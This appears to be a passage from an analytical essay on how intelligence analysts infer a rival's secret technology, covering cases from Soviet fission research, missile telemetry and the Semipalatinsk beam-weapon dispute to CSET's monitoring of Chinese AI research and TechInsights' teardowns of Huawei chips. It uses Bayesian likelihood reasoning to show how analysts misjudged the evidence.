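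Flerov had a particular reason to expect papers, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a later Soviet recollection that the complete lack of an American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. The lack of a reply to an important result is stronger evidence than a general decline in publishing, which the war would have caused anyway. TIME reported that *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

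But the silence began well before the American government had a serious bomb project. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how physicists imposed it on themselves. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold work on nuclear chain reactions. The plan nearly succeeded, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris decided to publish.

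In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. The government took no part, and its uranium committee was almost inactive. When Leo Szilard had asked for help that April, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

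An analyst who noticed the gap in late 1940 and inferred a large government project would therefore have been wrong. At that point the silence showed only that American physicists thought fission might be dangerous. It was better evidence of the scientists' fears than of what the government was building, although the government did have such a project by the time Flerov wrote to Stalin.

The number of missing papers was also small. In March 1946 the editor of *Physical Review*, John Tate, prepared to print 18 letters and articles that physicists had withheld during the war, according to APS News (2024). Two of them were about plutonium (element 94). Other papers were never written, but a gap of this size would be easy to miss in a count of thousands of papers. Flerov noticed it because he knew the subject and what should have come next.

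Shlapak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not be able to track a programme once it becomes secret. They suggest that intelligence agencies could use a sudden disappearance of papers to decide where to look. This is reasonable, but if analysts treat both a rise and a fall in publications as signs of a weapon, they must treat steady publication as evidence against one to avoid repeating the mistake of Clark's officer with the microphone. The possible observations can't all raise the odds of a weapon.

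Flerov also could not infer a bomb's design or completion date from the lack of publications, but a spy had already supplied Moscow with both. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway describes a secret British report that reached Moscow in October 1941. It estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take two or three years. The Soviets did nothing with the report at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further reports about German work. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter.

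### A watch on Chinese AI research

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have tried to apply this kind of monitoring to AI. *China's Advanced AI Research* proposed a "watchboard" for signs that Chinese organisations were moving towards general AI, which it defined as software that can work on its own in unfamiliar situations. The researchers combined a database of scientists and institutions with automated searches of papers, news and websites, mostly in Chinese. They wanted the watchboard to have a permanent staff of 11. By their account, China had been running a similar operation against American technology for six decades, with about 100,000 people.

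Hannas and his colleagues reported one success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, where an earlier project on general AI had ended in 2011. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute, papers on general AI, and 93 papers written jointly with researchers at the technology company Tencent, but no active programme to build general AI. They called this "likely a distinction without a difference", since the university was clearly moving in that direction. Many universities with an AI department and industrial partners would meet this generous standard for success, so the likelihood ratio can't be very high.

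The failure was in Wuhan, and it is more instructive because they already had the evidence. One professor there had received a brain-mapping grant of $10.2 million, almost 90 times the average for the AI-related brain research they were tracking. They had left it out of their totals as an outlier, which is often sensible in statistics but not in a warning system, whose purpose is to find outliers. Wuhan University's School of Information Management had also published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other institution on their list, though such a school might mostly apply AI rather than advance it. They recognised Wuhan's importance only in 2021, when the city opened an AI computing centre and a state institute announced a large model that would use the centre.

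The choice of search terms creates another problem. The proposed keyword list includes "brain transplant" and "brain in a vat" but not "large language model", even though the same report describes such models at Baidu and Alibaba. For "architecture search", a way to design neural networks automatically, the list gives a Chinese phrase that uses the word for buildings. It also includes "relative strength index", a stock-market measure with the same initials as recursive self-improvement. The list was a first attempt, and Hannas and his colleagues asked other experts to improve it. Their broader list of indicators was better because it included concentrations of computing power, which became central to later estimates of AI progress.

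CSET later launched the Emerging Technology Observatory, a public website with tools that track research papers and Chinese-language writing about technology. Such tools make it easier to follow known institutions and subjects, but a new developer can still emerge from outside them. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and was founded only in 2023.

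Flerov's method works less well on AI companies. Many now publish less about their best models, and they have commercial reasons to do so whether or not they have made a breakthrough. A missing paper is therefore only weak evidence of a breakthrough.

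## What do observed designs and test sites reveal?

Once a rival builds and tests something, outsiders can measure it. They can photograph a test site, record the signals a missile sends in flight, or buy a phone and cut open its chip. They then use physics to work out what the system can do, since the rival's engineers are bound by the same physical laws. These estimates are usually more reliable than those based on budgets or patent counts. Most of the mistakes come from assumptions analysts make where they lack measurements.

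### From a signal to a performance figure

American receivers could pick up a Soviet missile's telemetry, but it was hard to interpret. Smith notes that it could contain hundreds of traces and that only the designers knew which sensor each one came from, so American analysts had to work that out first.

One of the most useful traces came from the accelerometer. Analysts used it to find an engine's specific impulse, which is the pounds of thrust it gets for each pound of propellant it burns per second. At constant thrust, a rocket accelerates harder as it burns propellant and gets lighter. With acceleration measured in g, the pull of gravity at the earth's surface:

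specific impulse = time elapsed ÷ (1/first acceleration − 1/later acceleration)

If a missile takes 75 seconds to go from 2 g to 4 g, its specific impulse is 75 ÷ (1/2 − 1/4), or 300 seconds. The analyst also needs to know what signal strength corresponds to 1 g, and can measure it while the missile stands on its pad, where the accelerometer registers exactly 1 g. Wonus, in *The Case of the SS-6*, reports that analysts used pad signals this way for the first Soviet intercontinental missile and were certain of the result for its second stage.

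The formula does not include the missile's weight. A missile ten times as heavy with ten times the thrust would produce the same readings, so an analyst can know an engine's efficiency precisely but have little idea of its size.

Radar is similar. In 1958 the CIA flew modified transport planes through the Berlin air corridors to measure the power of a Soviet early-warning radar that threatened its U-2 spy planes. The first attempt was only partly successful, but according to Smith the work later showed that Soviet radars covered low altitudes far better than analysts had estimated. Strategic Air Command changed its bombers' wartime routes as a result. Errors in measuring a radar's power have a limited effect on estimates of its range, because range increases only with the fourth root of power. An analyst who puts the power at twice its true value overestimates the range by 19 percent, whereas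 every error in the laboratory budget carried through in full.

A successful test also shows the minimum a system can do, while physical limits set a maximum. For example, a missile can't be wider than its silo. But experts can misapply a physical limit. When R. V. Jones wanted an aircraft to search for the German bombing beams in 1940, Britain's leading authority on radio waves objected that the signal would have to bend around the earth to reach London. Clark thought it fortunate that Churchill didn't hear this opinion until the aircraft had found the beams.

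### Filling the gaps with American designs

The United States recorded telemetry from the SS-6 rocket for about ten years before the Soviets displayed it at the 1967 Paris Air Show. Wonus found that analysts had enough good data to reconstruct the rocket's design accurately, and that almost all their mistakes came from mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet engineers would make the same choices as American ones.

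The fuel is the best example. Two of the sensors recorded how fast the liquid was falling in the second stage's two tanks. To turn those speeds into volumes, an analyst also has to know how wide the tanks are:

ratio of volumes = ratio of falling speeds × ratio of tank areas

Analysts assumed that the tanks were equally wide, as in an American rocket. That gave a volume ratio of about 1 to 1, which pointed to an amine-based fuel burned with liquid oxygen. In Paris they saw that the lower tank was clearly narrower. The true ratio was about 1.6 to 1, which pointed to kerosene and was consistent with the Soviets' earlier announcements. An upper tank only about a quarter wider than the lower one (√1.6 ≈ 1.26) would explain the whole error.

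Analysts also missed the rocket's most surprising feature, engines with several combustion chambers each, although there was evidence of the same design in the SS-4 and SS-5. They assumed the first and second stages used different engines, as an American designer would have chosen, but telemetry indicated that the engines were the same. They based their estimate of the structure's weight on American rockets too. Some of their colleagues had identified the fuel correctly but lost the argument to people guided by what Wonus called the "divine righteousness of domestic design concepts".

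However, the analysts correctly estimated the payload, which was the most important figure. It depended mainly on the second stage's performance, which they had measured directly. Wonus advised analysts who must make assumptions to base them on the rival's earlier designs. Doing so would have helped with the engines, but this method fails when a rival changes its approach.

Sometimes analysts have only the general state of the art and their own country's technology to go on. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the first Soviet intercontinental missile acknowledges that its accuracy figure placed "considerable reliance" on the general state of the art and "US analogy", so readers could see that this figure was less reliable than others in the estimate.

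### The SS-8 and the second radar

The SS-8 missile first flew in April 1961, two months after another new missile, the SS-7. Brandwein's *The SS-8 Controversy* describes how analysts then argued about its size for more than three years. Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviets already had a large missile, the SS-6, and a small one, the SS-7, so they would develop a third only if it was larger still. CIA analysts disagreed. Telemetry couldn't easily settle the matter because it gives little information about size. Brandwein compared this to trying to tell from a car's dashboard whether the engine came from a Volkswagen or a Cadillac.

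Air Force contractors calculated from the SS-8 missile's fall through the atmosphere that its nose cone weighed about 25,000 pounds. The calculation assumed a simple cone with a rounded tip and failed for other shapes. The second stage's telemetry, however, resembled that of a space rocket stage with only about 65,000 pounds of thrust, far too little for such a load. The timing was also suspicious, because Yuri Gagarin went into orbit three days after the first SS-8 test and the Soviets would have had to launch both rockets from the same pad.

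Contractors then noticed that large engines take longer to shut down than small ones. In American engines, the time ranged from 0.09 seconds at 16,000 pounds of thrust to 0.54 seconds at 1.5 million. The SS-8's second stage took 0.16 to 0.18 seconds, which suggested 45,000 to 100,000 pounds of thrust. Those who believed the missile was large replied that no physical law connects thrust to shutdown time, and produced records of an American engine that had shut down much faster with a different valve. They were right. The pattern came from designers' habits, so it was much weaker evidence than the accelerometer formula, but it added some support to several other signs of a small missile.

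By the middle of 1962, according to Clark, nobody in the intelligence agencies could analyse the SS-8 objectively. He used the case to illustrate his maxim "Suspect all crusaders", meaning analysts who set out to prove something. An official paper in early 1963 gave both estimates of the missile's gross weight, about 160,000 pounds and about 660,000. Later that year a panel of six outside scientists spent a week on the evidence and decided that the missile was probably small. The Air Force lowered its estimate of the nose cone's weight to 10,000 pounds or a little more. In November 1964 the Soviets paraded the missile through Moscow, and analysts could see that its re-entry vehicle weighed between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds.

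The panel also looked at the SS-7 and found that the evidence for its small size was hardly any better. Everyone had expected a small missile, so nobody had disputed it. Agreement among analysts may therefore show only that they started with the same expectation.

Clark's third case concerned a Soviet radar for missile defence. Outside experts decided that a large flat structure beside the main antenna belonged to a second radar. CIA analysts studied Soviet antenna technology and concluded that it was a feed, the part that carries radio energy to the main antenna. The experts rejected this, so the analysts had to search for signals from a second radar that did not exist. They never found any, which should have counted heavily against the experts' view, because a radar has to transmit to be of any use. When the Soviets built the operational version, its flat structure was plainly not a radar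 antenna. The experts conceded that this structure was a feed but never admitted that they had been wrong about the earlier one.

### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

The most expensive mistake of this kind concerned a site about 35 miles south of the city of Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, had followed the site since 1973 and became convinced that the Soviets were testing a particle-beam weapon there, which would fire atomic particles at close to the speed of light to destroy American warheads. He retired in January 1977 and took his case to the public. In May, *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977) set out the evidence for readers of *Aviation Week* and reported that some officials expected a prototype as early as 1978 and an operational weapon by 1980.

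The site actually tested nuclear rocket engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it to produce thrust. Visitors confirmed this in September 1992. In *The Death-Beam Gap*, Pike (1992) reexamined each observation.

| What Americans observed | How Keegan and his supporters read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 200 by 700 feet, with concrete walls 10 feet thick | A hall for the particle accelerator and its power supply | A reactor test building, large enough to service three reactors |
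| Steel segments for spheres about 18 metres across, and chambers in the granite to hold them | Vessels to capture the energy of nuclear explosions and power the beam | Underground tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Rail tank cars full of liquid hydrogen | Coolant for long tubes that carried the beam | Deliveries for the underground tanks |
| Five rings of sensors around the building, about 5 km apart | Instruments to track the beam or measure its impact | Monitors for radiation from open-air tests |
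| Large hydrogen flames, and hydrogen with traces of tritium in the upper atmosphere | Waste gas from beam tests | Exhaust from the rocket reactors |

Analysts first thought the sensors were there to monitor drifting hydrogen, which was close to the truth. Some dropped the idea because the rings were so precisely laid out.

Keegan had few allies among senior officials. President Carter said he saw no likelihood of a Soviet breakthrough that would endanger the country. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said every technically qualified person he knew who had examined the claim thought it had no foundation. The CIA and Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, also rejected it. Daniel Graham, a former head of that agency, did too, although he had accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet defence spending. Graham objected that Keegan's argument needed a whole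 group of worst-case assumptions to be true at once. Robinson lists seven areas of physics in which the Soviets would have had to succeed. If each success had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all seven would be 21 percent.

Two expert panels had also examined the evidence. A panel of the Air Force's own Scientific Advisory Board rejected nearly all of it. According to an official Robinson quotes, the CIA's nuclear panel found no technical errors in the Air Force's work and accepted that the Soviets were working hard on beam technology, but not that they were using it at Semipalatinsk. This distinction was sensible, because Keegan's team answered each objection by showing that the Soviets knew how to do the thing in question. For instance, when physicists said that liquid hydrogen was too dangerous to use as a coolant, the team found Soviet papers on the subject. Such answers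 showed that the Soviets might be able to build the parts, but they weren't evidence that the building contained any.

Some critics reached the right conclusion for a poor reason. The United States had tried to develop a beam weapon, called Seesaw, and had given up. Robinson reports that scientists generally believed that if Americans had failed, the Soviets would certainly fail too. Clark had warned against this kind of sceptic. Keegan's supporters could also point out that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, told the Senate in 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was impossible.

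The CIA's panel and other physicists suggested about 20 other explanations, including a test site for supersonic ramjets and one for commercial nuclear reactors. The Air Force believed it had disproved them all. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket. The commercial reactor came closest, but a power station has no obvious need for trainloads of liquid hydrogen. The United States had just abandoned its own nuclear rocket programme when the Soviets started testing theirs, and the Soviets had announced nothing, so few Americans would have thought to look for one.

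A hypothetical example shows how leaving out an explanation can badly mislead an analyst. Suppose an analyst considers only a ramjet and a beam weapon, and at first thinks the ramjet four times as likely. The chance of seeing all this evidence is 10 percent if the site is for a beam weapon and 0.5 percent if it is for ramjets. The likelihood ratio is 20 to 1, so the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the beam. Now add a nuclear rocket, which the analyst at first thinks only as likely as the beam, but which would produce the same evidence 90 percent of the time. The probability of a beam weapon falls from 83 percent to about 10 percent. The analyst assessed both original explanations correctly, but the beam seemed likely only because the ramjet explained the evidence so poorly.

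Keegan's team expected the Soviets to vent hydrogen gas and early-warning satellites to detect it, and American officials later reported such releases. But a nuclear rocket also has to release hydrogen, so this successful prediction couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. An analyst can guard against this problem by reserving some probability for explanations nobody has thought of, and by asking people outside the dispute, such as American nuclear rocket engineers in this case, what else would need the same equipment.

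Pike notes that American intelligence reportedly observed more than half a dozen tests around 1976, which doesn't match the dates the Soviets later gave. Soviet scientists used a reactor at Semipalatinsk to test ideas for lasers, but the site had no particle-beam weapon. At the Sary Shagan test range, by contrast, the Soviets did have a laser, and the dispute was about its power. Some young Russian scientists had read the Western reports and were thrilled to be sent to Semipalatinsk to work on "Keegan's beam", but found when they arrived that it didn't exist. In Washington, the alarm helped to expand American research on beam weapons and lasers, which later became part of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

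### Taking a chip apart

A phone on sale in a shop is much easier to examine than a walled site in Central Asia. In August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese company under American export controls, released the Mate 60 Pro. Its published specifications mentioned satellite calls but, as The Express Tribune reported, gave no information about the chip's power. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, bought one and examined it.

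The chip measured 107 square millimetres, and features on its surface identified the manufacturer as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. TechInsights then measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins that carry current through each transistor, and the lowest layers of wiring. The spacings were tighter than in SMIC's older 14-nanometre process but wider than in the 5-nanometre chips TechInsights had seen from other makers. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process called N+2. Such names now refer to a generation of technology rather than the size of any one part. SMIC had reached this generation without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns and which export controls keep out of China.

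On NASA's scale this is the top level, a finished product in ordinary use. But the teardown did not show how many such chips SMIC could make, or at what cost. The main unknown was the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. A phone can't reveal the yield, because every chip in it has already passed its tests, and a working chip from a low-yield wafer looks like any other. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 600 chips of this size. At a yield of 80 percent, SMIC would need about 21,000 wafers for ten million phones, and at 30 percent about 56,000. Not knowing the yield also makes it hard for outsiders to count a rival's AI chips.

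Later teardowns corrected guesses about SMIC's progress. Early reports claimed that Huawei's next flagship phone, the Mate 70, had a 6-nanometre chip, but TechInsights opened one and found another 7-nanometre chip, according to PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70*. SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 chip in late 2025. After months of speculation that this was a 5-nanometre chip, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it significantly less advanced than commercial 5-nanometre chips. TechInsights also expected serious yield problems, according to Tom's Hardware, but it inferred them from the difficulty of the process and did not count failed chips.

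Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut through the same chip and compared it with one made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. SMIC's finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, closer together than the 36 nanometres of Intel's newest process. But SMIC fitted 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, only slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. Apple's low-power processor core was 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core and used 1 watt compared with Huawei's 4.5, so it did more than five times as much work per watt.

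Cross-sections also provide some evidence about manufacturing cost. The spacing of the finest wires suggests that SMIC printed lines and then used extra steps to turn each one into four, which is slow and leaves more room for error. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish this process from simpler doubling, but they could not tell what wavelength of light had printed a layer. The conclusion that SMIC did not use EUV therefore depends partly on knowing that it could not buy the machines, though a factory that had them would have little reason to use such a slow and error-prone process.

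In September 2026 Huawei announced the Kirin 9050 Pro. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports Huawei's claim that the chip has 55 percent more transistors per square millimetre from the same generation of manufacturing. Photographs released at the end of the month show two chips of about 121 square millimetres each, one on top of the other, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Huawei puts the density at about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million. Ahmad and Wagner had pointed out that this figure counts the transistors in all the layers but the area of only one. If so, each layer averages about 119 million per square millimetre, less than the older chip by Huawei's own measure. The gain is useful, but it comes from stacking and isn't evidence of a finer manufacturing process.

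The photographs also suggest that one of the two stacked chips handles processing and the other memory. Ahmad and Wagner had expected Huawei to split the processing itself between layers, which is harder. Outsiders were still guessing at yield three years after the first teardown. One commentator thought that the yield of the finished package might still be low, because Huawei used the chip only in its most expensive phones.

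### What a rival can hide or stage

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a rival can work out when none will be overhead. The Soviets scheduled reactor tests at Semipalatinsk for times when American imaging satellites could not see them. They could not hide the building or the tank cars this way, so the Americans saw plenty of equipment but had few chances to see what it did. Partial concealment may mislead analysts more than complete secrecy, because it leaves them with evidence that can support a theory but not test it.

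Evidence can also go missing without any deception. The Soviets usually fitted special pressure sensors to engines with several chambers, but only on early test flights. American receivers missed the powered part of the SS-6's early flights, so they did not record the clearest sign of how the engines worked.

A government can boast about weapons more easily than it can hide them. In late 1961, Marshal Moskalenko said that Soviet scientists had developed rockets that could deliver "100 million tons", apparently meaning the power of the warhead, and supporters of a large SS-8 treated this as confirmation. But a government that wants to look strong has reason to make such claims whether or not they are true, so the likelihood ratio between a true claim and a false one is close to 1. Parades are better evidence, but a missile on a truck can be an empty shell. The 1964 parade settled the SS-8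 dispute because analysts could compare the missile's size and shape with years of flight data. To fake a new missile convincingly, a rival would also have to fake flights with consistent accelerations and launch times, which might be harder than building the missile.

A company that sells millions of phones can't keep rivals from buying one. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*, but the firm still published its analysis of the Kirin 9030 two months later. A single phone may not be typical, however. Ahmad and Wagner opened several of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phones and found Chinese memory chips in some and Samsung's in others, so an analyst with only one phone could have misjudged whether Huawei still depended on foreign memory. Teardowns also reveal only what a company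 has chosen to sell. Huawei says it is testing faster processor cores in its laboratories, but outsiders can't examine them until they are in a product.

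## Does long-sustained effort mean the technology works?

While a rival's work stays in the laboratory, outsiders can often establish only that it is continuing. The same institutes keep hiring, and occasionally a new building goes up. Some analysts treat this as a persistence signal, meaning that they take many years of funding and staffing as evidence of progress. This is reasonable, because officials who fund a project can see results that outsiders can't, and they could spend the money on something else. If they keep renewing the project, they have probably seen results they like.

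How much outsiders can learn from a programme's survival depends on how readily officials cancel failing projects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance (odds of 3 to 7) that a secret programme is on track, and then learns that it has survived five reviews. A programme that is on track survives each review 95 percent of the time. A stalled programme survives each review 70 percent of the time if officials are strict, and 92 percent of the time if they are lenient.

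| | Strict officials | Lenient officials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an on-track programme survives five reviews | 0.95⁵ = 77% | 0.95⁵ = 77% |
| Chance that a stalled programme survives five reviews | 0.70⁵ = 17% | 0.92⁵ = 66% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.6 | 1.17 |
| Revised probability that the programme is on track | 66% | 33% |

If the officials are lenient, the five reviews are almost no evidence that the technology works. Even twenty reviews would raise the probability to only 45 percent. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats the reviews as independent, and an official who approved a project last year may find it awkward to reject it this year.

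The calculation also leaves out the movement of successful projects from research into production. Suppose that at each review 15 percent of on-track programmes move into production and 5 percent lose their funding, so 80 percent remain in research. Stalled programmes remain there 92 percent of the time, as before. If a programme is still in research after five reviews, the odds that it is on track have fallen by about half, and the probability has dropped from 30 percent to about 18. Five years of sustained effort can therefore be evidence for or against the technology working, depending on whether the programme has moved into production.

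### Two decades of Soviet lasers

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Directed Energy Weapons* (1985) gave both sides of the American debate over SDI an account of similar Soviet work on lasers, particle beams and microwaves.

The paper relied heavily on the size and length of the Soviet laser effort, which had begun in the 1960s under some of the country's best physicists. The Soviets had built more than half a dozen major research facilities and test ranges, and an estimated 10,000 scientists and engineers were working on lasers for weapons. Floor space had grown very fast for the first decade and was now growing by a few percent a year. By 1985 it about matched that of a typical big missile or space design bureau. The CIA had no cost data. Some people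 put the Soviet effort at three to five times the American one, but the agency thought nobody could estimate the ratio and said only that the Soviet programme was larger. On particle beams, the agency quoted a RAND study that praised the Soviets' "steady pursuit" of better accelerators.

Most of this evidence shows only that many people had worked on the problem for a long time. The CIA also said that the Soviets had worked on laser weapons for as long as the United States, which had none in service in 1985 after two decades of effort. The length of the Soviet effort was therefore weak evidence that the Soviets had put one in service.

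The agency did have some technical evidence. It judged Soviet lasers to be impressive in output power and roughly equal to American ones. But it also noted that the Soviets had kept working on types of laser that the United States had abandoned for more attractive ones, and it called Soviet work "cumulative" and American work "progressive". The Soviets could have persisted out of patience or, equally, because they found it hard to stop.

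The paper's boldest claim was that the Soviets already had a ground-based laser at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan, that could damage some American satellites. Elsewhere it said only that the laser could "interfere" with them. That is a much weaker claim, because dazzling a satellite's sensor takes far less power than damaging its structure. The CIA expected that the Soviets could have prototype laser weapons on the ground and in space by the late 1980s, and that they might deploy space lasers against satellites in the 1990s and against missiles after 2000.

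### What the visitors found

On 8 July 1989 a Soviet physicist, Evgeny Velikhov, took ten Americans to see the laser site. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) describes two systems there. One combined the beams of 19 ruby lasers that averaged 5 watts each, which together was about as much power as a bright light bulb used. The other was a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, but only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the device that pointed the beam at the sky. The mirrors had no cooling, and the computer used 1960s technology and took its input from punched cards.

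Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the party, had expected something like the 2-megawatt American laser at White Sands in New Mexico. In a report printed with Velikhov's article *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, he calculated that even at the full 20 kilowatts, the beam would be much weaker than sunlight when it reached a satellite. A beam of this wavelength that starts 30 centimetres wide spreads to about 40 metres at a distance of 500 kilometres, where even its centre would be only about 4 percent as intense as sunlight.

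The site's engineers had used the lasers to track aircraft fitted with special reflectors, up to 60 or 70 kilometres away. They had also tried to track a satellite with a reflector, most recently in August 1988, but had never followed it continuously. A weapon would have to track satellites without reflectors.

About a kilometre away, the visitors saw an empty, mostly underground room, perhaps 70 metres long, with blast doors. The engineers said that the Soviets had built it in about 1970 for a high-powered laser but had abandoned the project at an early stage. Using floor space to measure a programme can therefore mislead, because it counts unused buildings as well as those in use.

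"There is no change in our estimate," a Pentagon spokesman said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*. He added that the visitors' videotape confirmed what the Pentagon had been saying for four years. The visitors thought the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, replied that they had seen only a "snapshot" of part of a much larger effort.

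Gaffney had a point. The visit lasted about three hours, and no American laser expert took part. *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that Soviet scientists admitted that the site had begun as a weapons project and refused to discuss or open their laser research elsewhere. CIA analysts told the visitors that there might be a second laser facility at Sary Shagan. But American intelligence experts confirmed from the photographs that the visitors had seen the building the Pentagon had described in its publications. Possible Soviet work elsewhere was no reason to leave the estimate for that building unchanged.

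An internal Soviet document gives better evidence than either side had at the time. The undated *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, apparently from early 1987, argued against letting foreigners in. It put the main laser's power at about 5 kilowatts, even less than the visitors were told, and compared the ruby lasers to a museum piece. It warned that showing such old equipment would suggest "either our extreme backwardness or insincerity". Soviet officials had no obvious reason to understate the laser's power to one another.

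The note also supports the Pentagon's case, because it describes the main laser as a mock-up of a guidance system for space-defence weapons and states that any specialist would see it was not a measuring device. The visitors had heard that the site was for research on laser radar. So the Pentagon was right that the work was meant for weapons, but wrong about how far it had got. The Soviets' sustained effort had been a reasonable guide to their aims but a poor guide to their progress.

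Some American experts may have known this. In a July 1989 news report reproduced in The Living Moon's *Russian Military Outposts*, Representative John Spratt, one of the visitors, said that intelligence experts had privately doubted the laser because they saw no power supply large enough for a weapon. If Spratt was right, they had a better test than how long the work had lasted. The lack of a visible power supply isn't conclusive either, since a chemical laser gets its energy from its fuel and needs much less electricity.

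It is also unclear how long the effort lasted. Velikhov wrote that the government stopped its beam-weapon programme in about 1972, after scientists sent it a critical report. But *Academician Basov, high-power lasers and the antimissile defence problem* (Zarubin, 2002) describes a programme of high-power laser research that ran from 1964 to 1978 and created new research teams, design groups and test facilities. Velikhov was campaigning against SDI and may have wanted to play down the Soviet work, or he may have meant only one part of it. Teams and buildings can also outlast the purpose a government created them for, and they look much the same from outside afterwards.

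### Two programmes that kept each other going

The belief that the Soviets had a working laser was useful to people who wanted an American one. In 1989 the Pentagon cited Soviet anti-satellite weapons when it asked for $94.5 million to develop similar ones. Von Hippel guessed in a remark to reporters that Sary Shagan had won SDI an extra $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses Soviet archives to show that the Soviet arms industry likewise used SDI to win approval in July 1985 for two large packages of missile-defence and space projects, many of which it had started years earlier.

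In an earlier contest, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for very long periods. The United States began work in 1946. Garthoff (2016), a former CIA analyst, writes that the Air Force flew modified B-36 bombers 47 times between 1955 and 1957 with a small reactor on board, to test the shielding that would protect a crew. The reactor never powered the aircraft. But Soviet intelligence learned of a successful flight in December 1955 and concluded that the Americans were on their way to a nuclear-powered bomber. Soviet leaders, who had not treated the idea as a priority, revived their own programme.

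American analysts then estimated, on very little evidence, that the Soviets had such a programme. In November 1957 they reported "no positive evidence" of research specifically for a nuclear aircraft, but thought that the Soviets were probably testing reactor parts. More than two years later they had still not identified a specific programme, but they continued to believe that one existed. Air Force intelligence went further, saying in 1958 that a nuclear propulsion system might already be flying. That December *Aviation Week*, the magazine that later published Keegan's case for a beam weapon at Semipalatinsk, reported that the Soviets were flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. President Eisenhower replied that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the report. The magazine's editor later argued that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point".

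The analysts were right that a Soviet programme existed. But the Soviet test aircraft did not fly with a reactor until the summer of 1961, and its reactor didn't provide any thrust either. The flights showed that shielding the crew was too difficult, and long-range missiles had also made the bomber less useful. The Soviets cancelled the programme. President Kennedy had cancelled the American one in March, after it had cost about $7 billion.

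Garthoff found that American estimates of the Soviet programme followed the fortunes of the American programme more closely than they followed the evidence. Some of the agencies that judged the Soviet effort also wanted an American one, and until Kennedy's decision they were reluctant to weaken the argument for it. If each side carries on because it believes the other is carrying on, either programme is nearly as likely to survive when it is failing as when it is working. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so persistence is weak evidence that the technology works, and the two programmes can't be counted as independent evidence.

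Outsiders may also be wrong about whether a programme is still going. In October 1961 American analysts wrote that Soviet progress depended on whether the work had received continuous high-level support and avoided major setbacks, and called both uncertain. By then the programme was finished or nearly finished, but the analysts did not say that the Soviets might have cancelled it until July 1963. In November 1961 the Soviet defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a story that the country had built and flown a nuclear-powered aircraft. This would have been a cheap way to make a finished programme seem active, but Garthoff found no sign that anyone carried out the plan.

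### The same scientists, two different outcomes

The nuclear rocket that Keegan's team mistook for a beam weapon had an even longer history. According to CIA's *The Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program* (1991), the Soviets had worked on nuclear rockets for more than 30 years and progressed slowly. They started testing fuel in 1962 but did not begin tests at nearly full scale until 1975. By 1991 they had not got beyond testing components.

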